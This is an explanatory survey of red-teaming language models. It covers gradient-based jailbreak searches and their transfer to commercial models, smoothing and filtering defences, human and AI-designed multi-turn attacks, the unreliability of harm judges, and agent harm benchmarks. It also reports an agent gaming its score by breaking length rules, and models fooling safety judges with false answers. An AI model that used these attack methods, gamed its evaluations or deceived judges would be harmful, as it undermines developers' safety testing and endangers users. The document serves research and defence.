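Bullwinkel and colleagues found LLM judges adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related topics, where the team still relied on human specialists.

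### Changes for agents

PyRIT was a better starting point for agents than Counterfit, because its targets could already place text where another system would find it. Microsoft's *Releases* page records that version 0.10.0 added support for models that make tool calls and a target that operates Microsoft's Copilot assistants through a browser. Developers also connected PyRIT's prompt injection attack to an AI recruiter and added a scorer that evaluates the whole conversation instead of a single reply.

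The same version separated objectives from prompts. An objective might be to obtain an offensive joke, while the prompt wraps that request in a story about a dead grandmother. Scorers had sometimes received only the prompt, which made it harder to tell whether the reply had achieved the attacker's aim. Microsoft also rewrote the orchestrators as new attack components, so code written for the orchestrators had to change.

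Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes a commercial service built on PyRIT. At its launch in April 2025, the service ran single-turn attacks designed to elicit harmful content, and it reported an attack success rate. Microsoft later extended it to agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* found that PyRIT had no built-in way to run an agent, make its tool calls or check whether the surrounding system enforced its restrictions. Support for models that make tool calls may not be enough, because a tester also needs a mailbox or file system for the agent to act on and a way to check what the agent did to it.

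### Other tools and their upkeep

NVIDIA's garak also tests language models, by sending them a large set of probes for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks, much as a vulnerability scanner checks a network. PyRIT is more of a toolkit for red teams that want to script their own attacks. Both are under active development. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) dates garak's latest release to 16 October 2026 and PyRIT's to 4 September, with code changes to both in November.

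The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans, another library of attacks, date from when most research on such attacks was about classifiers. Agent Security Index compares 16 tools, but does not include either library or Counterfit. The comparison covers only tools for language model applications and agents, so a library it omits may still be used for classifiers.

### Assumptions in the code

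Counterfit depended less on access than many classifier tools, because HopSkipJump could attack a model over the internet without seeing its weights.

The test of success was the biggest obstacle. The attacks used labels or scores both to guide their search and to determine when to stop. Replacing the label with an LLM judge would have meant replacing most of the attacks too, because an algorithm that makes thousands of comparisons needs them to be fast and consistent.

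Counterfit also fixed what was tested and what the attacker could do. Each attack started with one sample and altered it, so it could not include a conversation or a web page that the model might read later. The search assumed that the system would always respond to the same input in the same way.

PyRIT removed most of these restrictions for chat models, but none of the six components that Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe checks whether the model has recognised that it is being tested.

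## Gradient attacks and smoothing defences applied to language models

In 2023, researchers tried gradient attacks on chat models. These attacks had worked very well on image classifiers, but they worked badly on text until researchers turned them into a much slower kind of search. Defences adapted from image research then stopped most of the attacks this search produced, but were much less effective against reworded requests.

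### Why the gradient step fails on words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A model replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers that the rest of the network computes with.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate how the loss changes with each number in a token's embedding, just as with pixels. A pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.51 and still be valid, but a small step away from the embedding of "cat" leads to a point that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token usually brings back "cat". The gradient may be inaccurate for a step large enough to reach another token, because it describes only small changes.

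The attacker's goal is also harder to write down. An attack on a classifier raises the loss for the correct label, but no formula defines a harmful answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, considered aiming for one particular harmful text but rejected this because a request has many possible harmful answers, and the model may rarely give the chosen one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, also point out that a model writes one token at a time, so scoring a whole answer means generating it and then computing gradients back through every step.

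Both teams aimed at the beginning of the answer instead. Zou and colleagues chose an agreeable opening phrase that repeats the request, because a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. If x is the prompt and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the phrase, the loss is

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the phrase has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is 6.9, and the phrase has a probability of about 0.001. Raising each token's probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 1.05 and raises the phrase's probability to about 0.35.

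The target phrase repeats the request because a search for a single word of agreement could succeed by changing the subject, with the model agreeing to something harmless. Even with a longer phrase, the loss measures only how the answer begins. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a model produced the targeted swear word and then wrote that it was joking.

### Weak on text, strong on images

Carlini and colleagues first tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic answers. Each attack could choose 30 tokens and counted as successful if the model produced a particular toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded at most 8 percent of the time and GBDA at most 1 percent.

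Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They used brute force to find texts that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, output a very unlikely token, then tested whether the attacks could find any text with the same effect. ARCA solved 11 percent of the cases and GBDA 3 percent. With ten times as many tokens to choose, they solved only 31 and 10 percent. The low scores on Vicuna were therefore not evidence that it was safe. Masked gradients had similarly misled testers of image classifiers, but GPT-2 had no defence that could have masked its gradients.

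The results were very different for models that accept pictures as well as text, some of which contained Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by projected gradient descent, using the same kind of stand-in goal. The attack succeeded every time on all the models they tried, within 500 steps. They set no real limit on how far the image could change, but small changes were enough.

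The two attacks worked on different kinds of input. An attacker can change pixels by small amounts but has to swap whole tokens. An image also gives the attacker many more numbers to adjust, which may have helped. The age of the methods can't explain the difference in results, because projected gradient descent had been the standard image attack since 2017, while ARCA was new in 2023.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result without any picture. The researchers used the sign of the gradient to adjust the embeddings of a Llama 2 chat model directly, allowing values that match no token. The model gave the agreeable opening every time, and the attack was orders of magnitude faster than attacks on text. So a text model is easy to attack with the old method once its input is continuous. Anyone who downloads a model's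 weights can feed in such embeddings, though nobody can type them into a chat window.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would work, and a month later Zou and colleagues published one. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient, looks for 20 tokens to add after a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ possibilities, or roughly 10⁹⁰. The search starts from any 20 tokens and repeats four operations:

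1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap of a single token would lower the loss.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. Keep the best of the 512.

The search evaluates 256,000 candidates over 500 rounds. Trying every possible swap instead of using the gradient would take about 640,000 evaluations in each round.

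The gradient guides attacks on language models less directly than attacks on images. Projected gradient descent moves the image in the direction the gradient gives, while greedy coordinate gradient uses the gradient only to choose which token substitutions to try. The image attack by Carlini and colleagues also took up to 500 steps, but it evaluated one image at each step instead of 512 texts. Over 500 steps, greedy coordinate gradient tests 256,000 texts, which is such a tiny share of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes that a failed search is very weak evidence that no harmful input exists.

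Small changes to the search greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, it made Vicuna output an exact harmful text in 25 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for greedy coordinate gradient. Anyone who tested Vicuna with AutoPrompt alone would have greatly overestimated its safety.

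A single set of added tokens often worked for many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one set on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98 percent of those with Vicuna and 84 percent with a Llama 2 chat model.

The search needs the model's weights, but the texts it found often worked on models whose weights were private. Zou and colleagues ran it on open models and tried the resulting texts on commercial ones. At least one of several texts worked for 86.6 percent of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent with GPT-4 and 2.1 percent with Claude 2. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models, had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Running the search for too long made the texts transfer less well, because they became too specialised to the open models.

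Some requests still failed on GPT-3.5 after 256,000 evaluations by the program, so one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one. Nearly all of the reworded requests then worked.

### Perplexity filters

The texts that greedy coordinate gradient finds usually look like gibberish, which suggests an easy defence. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

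exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model typically gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A string of unrelated tokens might score in the thousands. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above some threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested such filters, which were among the first defences tried against the new attack.

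Perplexity filters reduce the success of greedy coordinate gradient to almost zero, but they offer no guarantee. They detect a side effect of one search method, like the early detector that looked for grey traces around altered digits. Later attacks avoided the filters by searching for text that reads naturally, and a request that a person rewords in ordinary English should not trigger them either.

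### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes a few random characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. It then checks which answers are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. This works because the tokens added by the attack are fragile. Changing 10 percent of their characters was often enough to cut the attack's success rate below 1 percent.

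The guarantee assumes that the attack fails if at least k characters of the added text change, and works otherwise. For the attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 were added text. Changing 10 percent of such a prompt alters 16 characters. If k is 8, each altered copy has about a 78 percent chance of defeating the attack, and ten copies produce a safe result about 99 percent of the time.

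SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the guarantee for images, which holds for any change to the image within a set size. It covers only attacks that stop working when a few characters change, and the defence cannot force attackers to use that kind. A reworded request may still work after such changes, because a language model, like a human reader, can understand a paragraph with several typing errors.

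Robey and colleagues tested this with PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request in ordinary language until another model complies. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by 60 percent and a perplexity filter reduced it by 32 percent. They also designed an attack specifically against SmoothLLM, which did no better than the standard attack. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attempt by the people who built the defence.

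SmoothLLM takes much less computation than the attack, since it rarely needs more than 20 copies of the prompt. Even two copies cut the attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 52 percent to about 3 percent. But changing characters also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the random character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning, and reported a better balance between safety and usefulness.

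### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that does not depend on how fragile the attack is. Its defence, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. The defence checks the whole prompt, then erases up to d tokens one at a time from the end, checking what remains after each erasure. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful.

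The guarantee holds because, when an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the defence rejects the attack, whichever tokens the attacker chose. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which was 92 percent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 percent with a small classifier trained for the task. The 100 percent was measured on 120 requests from the same collection as the training examples, so it may not hold for other kinds of request.

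Kumar and colleagues decided against a majority vote because its guarantee could cover at most half as many added tokens as the defence erases. A vote requires most of the shortened versions to look harmful, while erase-and-check flags a prompt if even one does. This strict rule is workable because an attacker gains nothing by making a safe request look harmful. The defence still has to let ordinary users through, and the basic version passed at least 97 percent of safe prompts.

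The running time rises quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. The small classifier took 0.3 seconds to cover a single block of 30 tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, but 28 seconds to cover just six tokens scattered through it.

The guarantee also assumes that the prompt still contains the harmful request word for word, alongside the added tokens. If someone rewords the request, erasing tokens cannot recover the original. Schwinn and colleagues replaced the harmful words in a request with vague ones, then searched for added tokens that would produce the harmful answer anyway. The filter flagged neither part, and the model gave the agreeable opening they wanted. This did not disprove the guarantee, which doesn't cover reworded requests. They presented the attack as one example, not a full evaluation, but it took them less than a day.

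| Defence | What it guarantees | Why rewording gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Nothing | Ordinary sentences are not surprising |
| SmoothLLM | A high chance of a safe result if changing k characters breaks the attack | The meaning survives a few typing errors |
| Erase-and-check | Detection if the filter flags the plain request and the attacker adds at most d tokens | The plain request is no longer in the prompt |

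Image defences were just as narrow, but a tiny change to every pixel at least preserves the picture's meaning. In text, the number of changed tokens or characters is not a reliable measure of how much the meaning has changed. A rewording can change every token and still ask for the same thing, while one added "not" can reverse a request. A proof that covers only a small number of edits therefore provides little assurance against the attacks that ordinary users are most likely to try.

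### People with several turns

By 2024, some defences had reduced the success rate of automated attacks to nearly zero on standard tests. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested such defences against experienced human attackers. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes and unlimited conversation turns.

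Against three defences whose weights were public, people succeeded on 52, 75 and 88 percent of the requests. Six automated attacks, including greedy coordinate gradient, succeeded on 8, 10 and 68 percent, even counting a request as a success if any of the six worked. People also succeeded on 70 percent of the requests against a fourth, private defence, against which earlier automated attacks had never succeeded. Li and colleagues published 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, after removing sensitive material.

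They warned against treating this as a direct comparison of people and programs. The programs had one turn each, while more than nine in ten of the successful human attacks on these requests used several. Some programs could see the model's weights, unlike the people, and the people cost far more. The extra turns probably explain part of the human advantage. The automated attack in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 86 percent of the time over five turns but only 35 percent in one. The study is therefore better evidence that testing single messages was not enough than that people will always beat programs.

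### Attacks designed by AI systems

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks on image classifiers could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could automate them. They gave agents the code of 51 published image defences and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. An agent succeeded if its altered images cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

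The best agent on the 51 real defences broke 11 of them, or 21 percent. It got 31 running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22, but never found a proper fix for masked gradients. A different agent broke 18 of the 24 exercises, or 75 percent. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have, so some of the apparent robustness came only from the age of the code. The agents used models from early 2025, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

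A year later, *Claudini* (2026) used agents to write new attack algorithms for language models. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published methods and their results. It proposed a new method, coded and ran it, and used the result to plan the next, usually for about 100 rounds. The best new algorithm got harmful requests past an OpenAI safety filter 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best published method.

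A second algorithm was developed on unrelated models, where the task was to make them output random tokens. It then succeeded in all 50 prompt injection tests on a Meta model trained to resist such attacks. The best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82 percent.

Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. The same agent did much worse when greedy coordinate gradient was its only starting method, even with internet access. Late in one run, the agent also began to game its score, for example by making the added text longer than the rules allowed. This improved its results on the training task but not on unseen ones.

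*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least survive this kind of search. That seems reasonable for developers who can give the agent their model's weights, since the agent found attacks that 33 human-designed methods had missed. Surviving the search would not show that a defence is safe, because these algorithms need gradients and do not attack through conversation.

Other AI attackers do hold conversations. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models talk nine widely used models into harmful answers, with an overall success rate of 97 percent. This is higher than any rate Li and colleagues reported for people, but those people were attacking models with special defences. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that most methods still relied heavily on strategies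 designed by people. Rando and colleagues still judged attacks written by hand to be stronger in 2026.

So automated search now works better than the algorithms that researchers wrote by hand, at least where it can use gradients. It is less clear whether it works as well as skilled people attacking through conversation, because the success rates were measured on different targets. The models have also improved quickly since most of these tests.

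Automated search has succeeded most clearly where a program can easily score each attempt. AutoAdvExBench checks image labels. The two *Claudini* tests were almost as simple to score, since the safety filter gives a verdict and the prompt injection tests looked for a particular word. A search for harmful answers needs a judge instead. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites an entire attack program and keeps the changes that raise its score from a panel of three judges. Such an agent may find mistakes in the judges instead of weaknesses in the model.

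## Judging whether a language model's answer is harmful

A program can check a classifier's label, but a person or an automated method has to judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful. Since 2023, researchers have used four main methods: a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the task, a graded rubric, and a general language model instructed to rate the answer.

### Refusal phrases

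The simplest scorer checks an answer for phrases that suggest refusal and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reproduces the list of phrases that Zou and colleagues used for the greedy coordinate gradient attack. It includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and even "Hello!".

Phrase matching can mistake harmful instructions for a refusal when they end with a warning that the act is illegal, and it can count gibberish as a success. Flagging harmless answers seems to be the more common mistake. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared phrase matching with three experts' verdicts on 100 answers. Phrase matching wrongly flagged 53.2 percent of the harmless answers and missed 13.2 percent of the harmful ones.

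Looking for signs of compliance instead can produce false positives. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

### HarmBench's trained classifier

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, replaced the phrase list with a classifier that reads both the request and the answer. The classifier is a Llama 2 model trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. On about 600 answers that people had labelled, it matched their labels 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for phrase matching. The gap was wider for answers that began with a refusal and then complied, where the classifier judged 95.7 percent correctly and phrase matching 45.2 percent.

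HarmBench counts a model's clear attempt to comply with a harmful request as a successful attack, even if the code in its answer doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure a model's safety training separately from its ability. The drawback is that a high attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean an attacker gets anything usable.

No judge is needed when a program can check the outcome directly. HarmBench does this for copyrighted text by comparing the answer with the original, and people testing agents can check what has changed in a mailbox or file system. A scorer that reads only text would miss an agent that refuses in words but carries out the task.

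### StrongREJECT and useless answers

An earlier paper claimed a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 just from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. Its evidence included the beginning of an answer that seemed to give dangerous instructions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result, read the answers in full, and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

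Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, therefore measures how useful an answer would be to an attacker. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that is not a refusal and gets 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.50 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

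Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 answers. On average, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT's rubric scored them only 0.012 too high, and HarmBench's classifier 0.013. The researchers then used the rubric to score 37 jailbreaks, most of which did much worse than the papers that introduced them had reported.

Jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues applied the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its refusal training. Dolphin would have answered the requests anyway, so if a jailbreak made its answers worse, it must have made the model less capable. They also used the jailbreaks to rewrite harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to worsen the answers most.

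A low score on the rubric may only reflect a model's lack of ability, as with the Base64 requests that Microsoft's red team tried. The rubric also gives higher scores to convincing answers, even if they are false. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research by Panfilov and colleagues in which models fooled safety judges with answers that sounded harmful but were deliberately false.

### One set of answers, three scorers

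In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests per model. They scored the answers in three ways: phrase matching, an older trained classifier (not HarmBench's), and a Qwen3 model applying StrongREJECT's rubric. The table gives average success rates for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
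|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation looks like the best attack under phrase matching and the worst under the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to translated requests, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier is stricter than the rubric on fiction but more lenient on translation, and without human labels nobody can tell how often each was right.

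### How 5 percent becomes 14 percent

Even a fairly good judge can badly distort a low success rate. Suppose an attack produces a harmful answer 5 percent of the time, and the judge flags 90 percent of harmful answers but also 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are harmful and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless answers. The reported success rate is 140 in 1,000, or 14 percent, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless.

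Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978 and was designed for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the reported rate, q₁ is the share of real successes that the judge correctly labels as such, and q₀ is the share of failures that it correctly labels as such. In the example this gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5 percent. Researchers need a sample of human-labelled answers to estimate q₀ and q₁.

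*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If q₁ is 0.55 and q₀ is 0.50, the denominator is 0.05, so a one-percentage-point error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

False alarms also accumulate when an attacker gets several attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, a model that gives only harmless answers has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being flagged at least once in ten attempts.

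Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can give a misleading comparison of them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both models produce harmful answers half the time and the judge is right about 80 percent of each model's answers. The judge's errors are mostly missed harmful answers on the first model and mostly flagged harmless ones on the second. As a result, the reported success rate is 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second.

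### How reliable the judges are

The case for using language models as judges is strong. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each agreed with human verdicts more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for phrase matching. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 92 percent of answers, close to the experts' own agreement of 93 percent. A general model also needs only new instructions, not training, to judge a new kind of harm. Judges are also fast and cheap enough that Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of StrongREJECT's requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

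*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance on average. On answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unmodified harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier was right only 45 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

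The researchers had people label only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. They then balanced the sample for their accuracy tests so that half the answers really were harmful. The sample left out the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. The results therefore mean that judges are poor at telling which suspicious answers are really harmful, not that they are wrong about half of all answers. Those suspicious answers largely determine whether a reported success is real.

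*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On one dataset, StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5 percent of answers and HarmBench on 88.3 percent. On another, which excluded refusals, JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5 percent accurate, but more than a third of the answers it flagged as harmful were harmless.

Judges can also make attacks look weaker than they are. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge agreed with people on 91 percent of its own answers but only 13 percent of DeepSeek-7B's. Every disagreement about DeepSeek's answers was a harmful answer that the judge missed. Researchers therefore need human labels for each model they test, because a judge's error rates on one model may not hold for another.

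### Datasets, settings and sampling

Judging is the last stage of a test, and choices made at earlier stages also affect the result. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) goes through the stages in order.

The datasets used to test attacks on language models usually contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. Many researchers use even fewer requests, sometimes only 40 or 50, without explaining how they chose them. Some of the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one dataset included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

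The details of how an attack is run also affect its measured success rate. Llama 2 begins its answers with an invisible space token. The greedy coordinate gradient attack succeeded on 91 percent of requests when Beyer and colleagues accounted for this token, but on 63 percent when they ignored it. On Llama 3.1 8B, reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision moved the success rate between 71 and 85 percent. Leaving out the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, reduced the rate to 47 percent.

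Whether a harmful answer appears also depends on how the model picks its words. Most tests have it choose the likeliest token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. Chat services usually add some randomness, which occasionally produces a harmful answer that such a test would miss. Nguyen and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 with ordinary random settings. None succeeded on the first try. After 100 tries at each request, half of the requests had succeeded according to the rubric and all of them according to phrase matching, though some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

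Repeated attempts can make an attack method look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one method scored 89 percent with 392 attempts per request, while greedy coordinate gradient scored 31 percent with one.

Beyer and colleagues scored 5.27 million answers with both HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's. The gap between the two attack success rates varied by up to 25 percentage points across attacks and up to 24 across models. Human labels would have shown which classifier was more accurate, but labeling every answer at the price Souly and colleagues paid would have cost almost $10 million.

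The choice of judge can affect whether one model looks safer than another. In published results for StrongREJECT, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 87.5 percent of requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78.9 percent, a statistically significant difference. With human labels, the figures were 92 and 90 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. Beyer and colleagues still accepted the original paper's overall conclusions because the team behind it had also run larger internal tests.

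### Defences that use the judge's signal

A defence can score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring method. If a developer trains a model to begin every answer with "I'm sorry", phrase matching will count every attack as a failure, even if the rest of each answer is as harmful as before. Language models used as judges can also be swayed by an apology. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening shifted such judges' preferences by up to 98 percent.

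If a developer uses the same judge to filter a model's answers and to test the filtered system, the test will miss the same harmful answers as the filter. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge catches 180 of them. The filter blocks those 180, so the test measures a rate of zero harmful answers, even though the other 20 still reach users. The filter has made the system safer, but an attacker who knows about it will aim for the kinds of harmful answers that the judge misses.

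JailbreakBench bars both attacks and defences from using its judge. HarmBench provides one classifier for development and reserves another for the final test. This helps only partly, because the development classifier also made 26 of the 41 mistakes that the test classifier made on the labelled answers.

### Models that refuse too much

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Over-refusal tests measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, the best-known example, has 250 such requests, and a good model should answer all of them, including one about how to stab a balloon so that it pops.

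Beyer and colleagues argue that developers of defences should always report both results, but found that few do. Many report only a test of general ability, which may contain nothing that an overcautious model would refuse. Over-refusal tests also take little compute, since each request needs only one answer and no search for an attack.

The main difficulty in testing whether models refuse harmless requests is finding requests that are clearly harmless. One dataset larger than XSTest includes a request for how to write an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A developer might reasonably want a model to refuse that. XSTest avoids such cases but is small. On it, o1 handled about 232 requests correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, which is not a significant difference.

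### Models that change without notice

Many companies let outsiders use a model only through an API, an internet connection to the company's computers. The company can then change the model without telling anyone, as Mazeika and colleagues warned, or withdraw it within a year. If a researcher repeats a test six months later and fewer jailbreaks succeed, the model may have become safer, or it may have only learned to refuse the jailbreaks in the test. If the judge also runs behind an API, the judge may have changed instead.

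Saving every answer solves part of this problem, because the researcher can score the old answers again. A different result would show that the judge has changed or is inconsistent. But nobody can prompt the old model again. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly for this reason, and partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful material for judging.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT both offer judges that researchers can download and keep using unchanged as new models come out. But HarmBench's classifier learned from answers that models gave in 2023 and early 2024, so researchers need to check it against new human labels when they use it on later models.

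## Refusal training tested in agents

Most jailbreak tests score what a model writes, but an agent can do harm without writing anything harmful, for example by exporting a file of patient records. Developers teach refusal mostly through written answers, so researchers have tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse it when they can carry it out, and found that they often do not. These tests cover harmful requests from users, not instructions planted by outsiders.

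### BrowserART and AgentHarm

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Each task has a chat version and a browser version. For example, the chat version of one task asks for an email that persuades somebody to reveal their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a given address. The harm is in the text the agent posts or sends in 47 of the tasks, and comes from a series of actions, such as repeatedly clicking an advertisement to commit fraud, in the other 53.

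When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of the 100 tasks as a chatbot and 74 percent as a browser agent. The researchers then reworded the requests that the agents had refused. This raised the GPT-4o agent's total to 98 percent, and that of an agent based on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, from 13 to 63 percent. These figures include failed attempts.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks (440 with variations) in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. The tools are simulated, and each task needs two to eight of them. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and order a passport by email. A program checks that the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. An LLM judges only whether the email asks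 for the passport. An agent that passes some checks gets partial credit.

On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, GPT-4o refused 48.9 percent of the time and had an average harm score of 48.4 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2 percent of the time and scored 13.5 percent. A slightly modified chatbot jailbreak cut their refusal rates to 13.6 and 16.7 percent and raised their harm scores to 72.7 and 68.7 percent. The jailbreak did not make the agents noticeably less capable. When the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse, it scored 81.9 percent on the harmful tasks and 82.0 percent on harmless versions of them. Souly and colleagues had found that jailbreaks tend to make chat answers worse. AgentHarm used only one jailbreak and fairly easy tasks, so its different result may not generalize.

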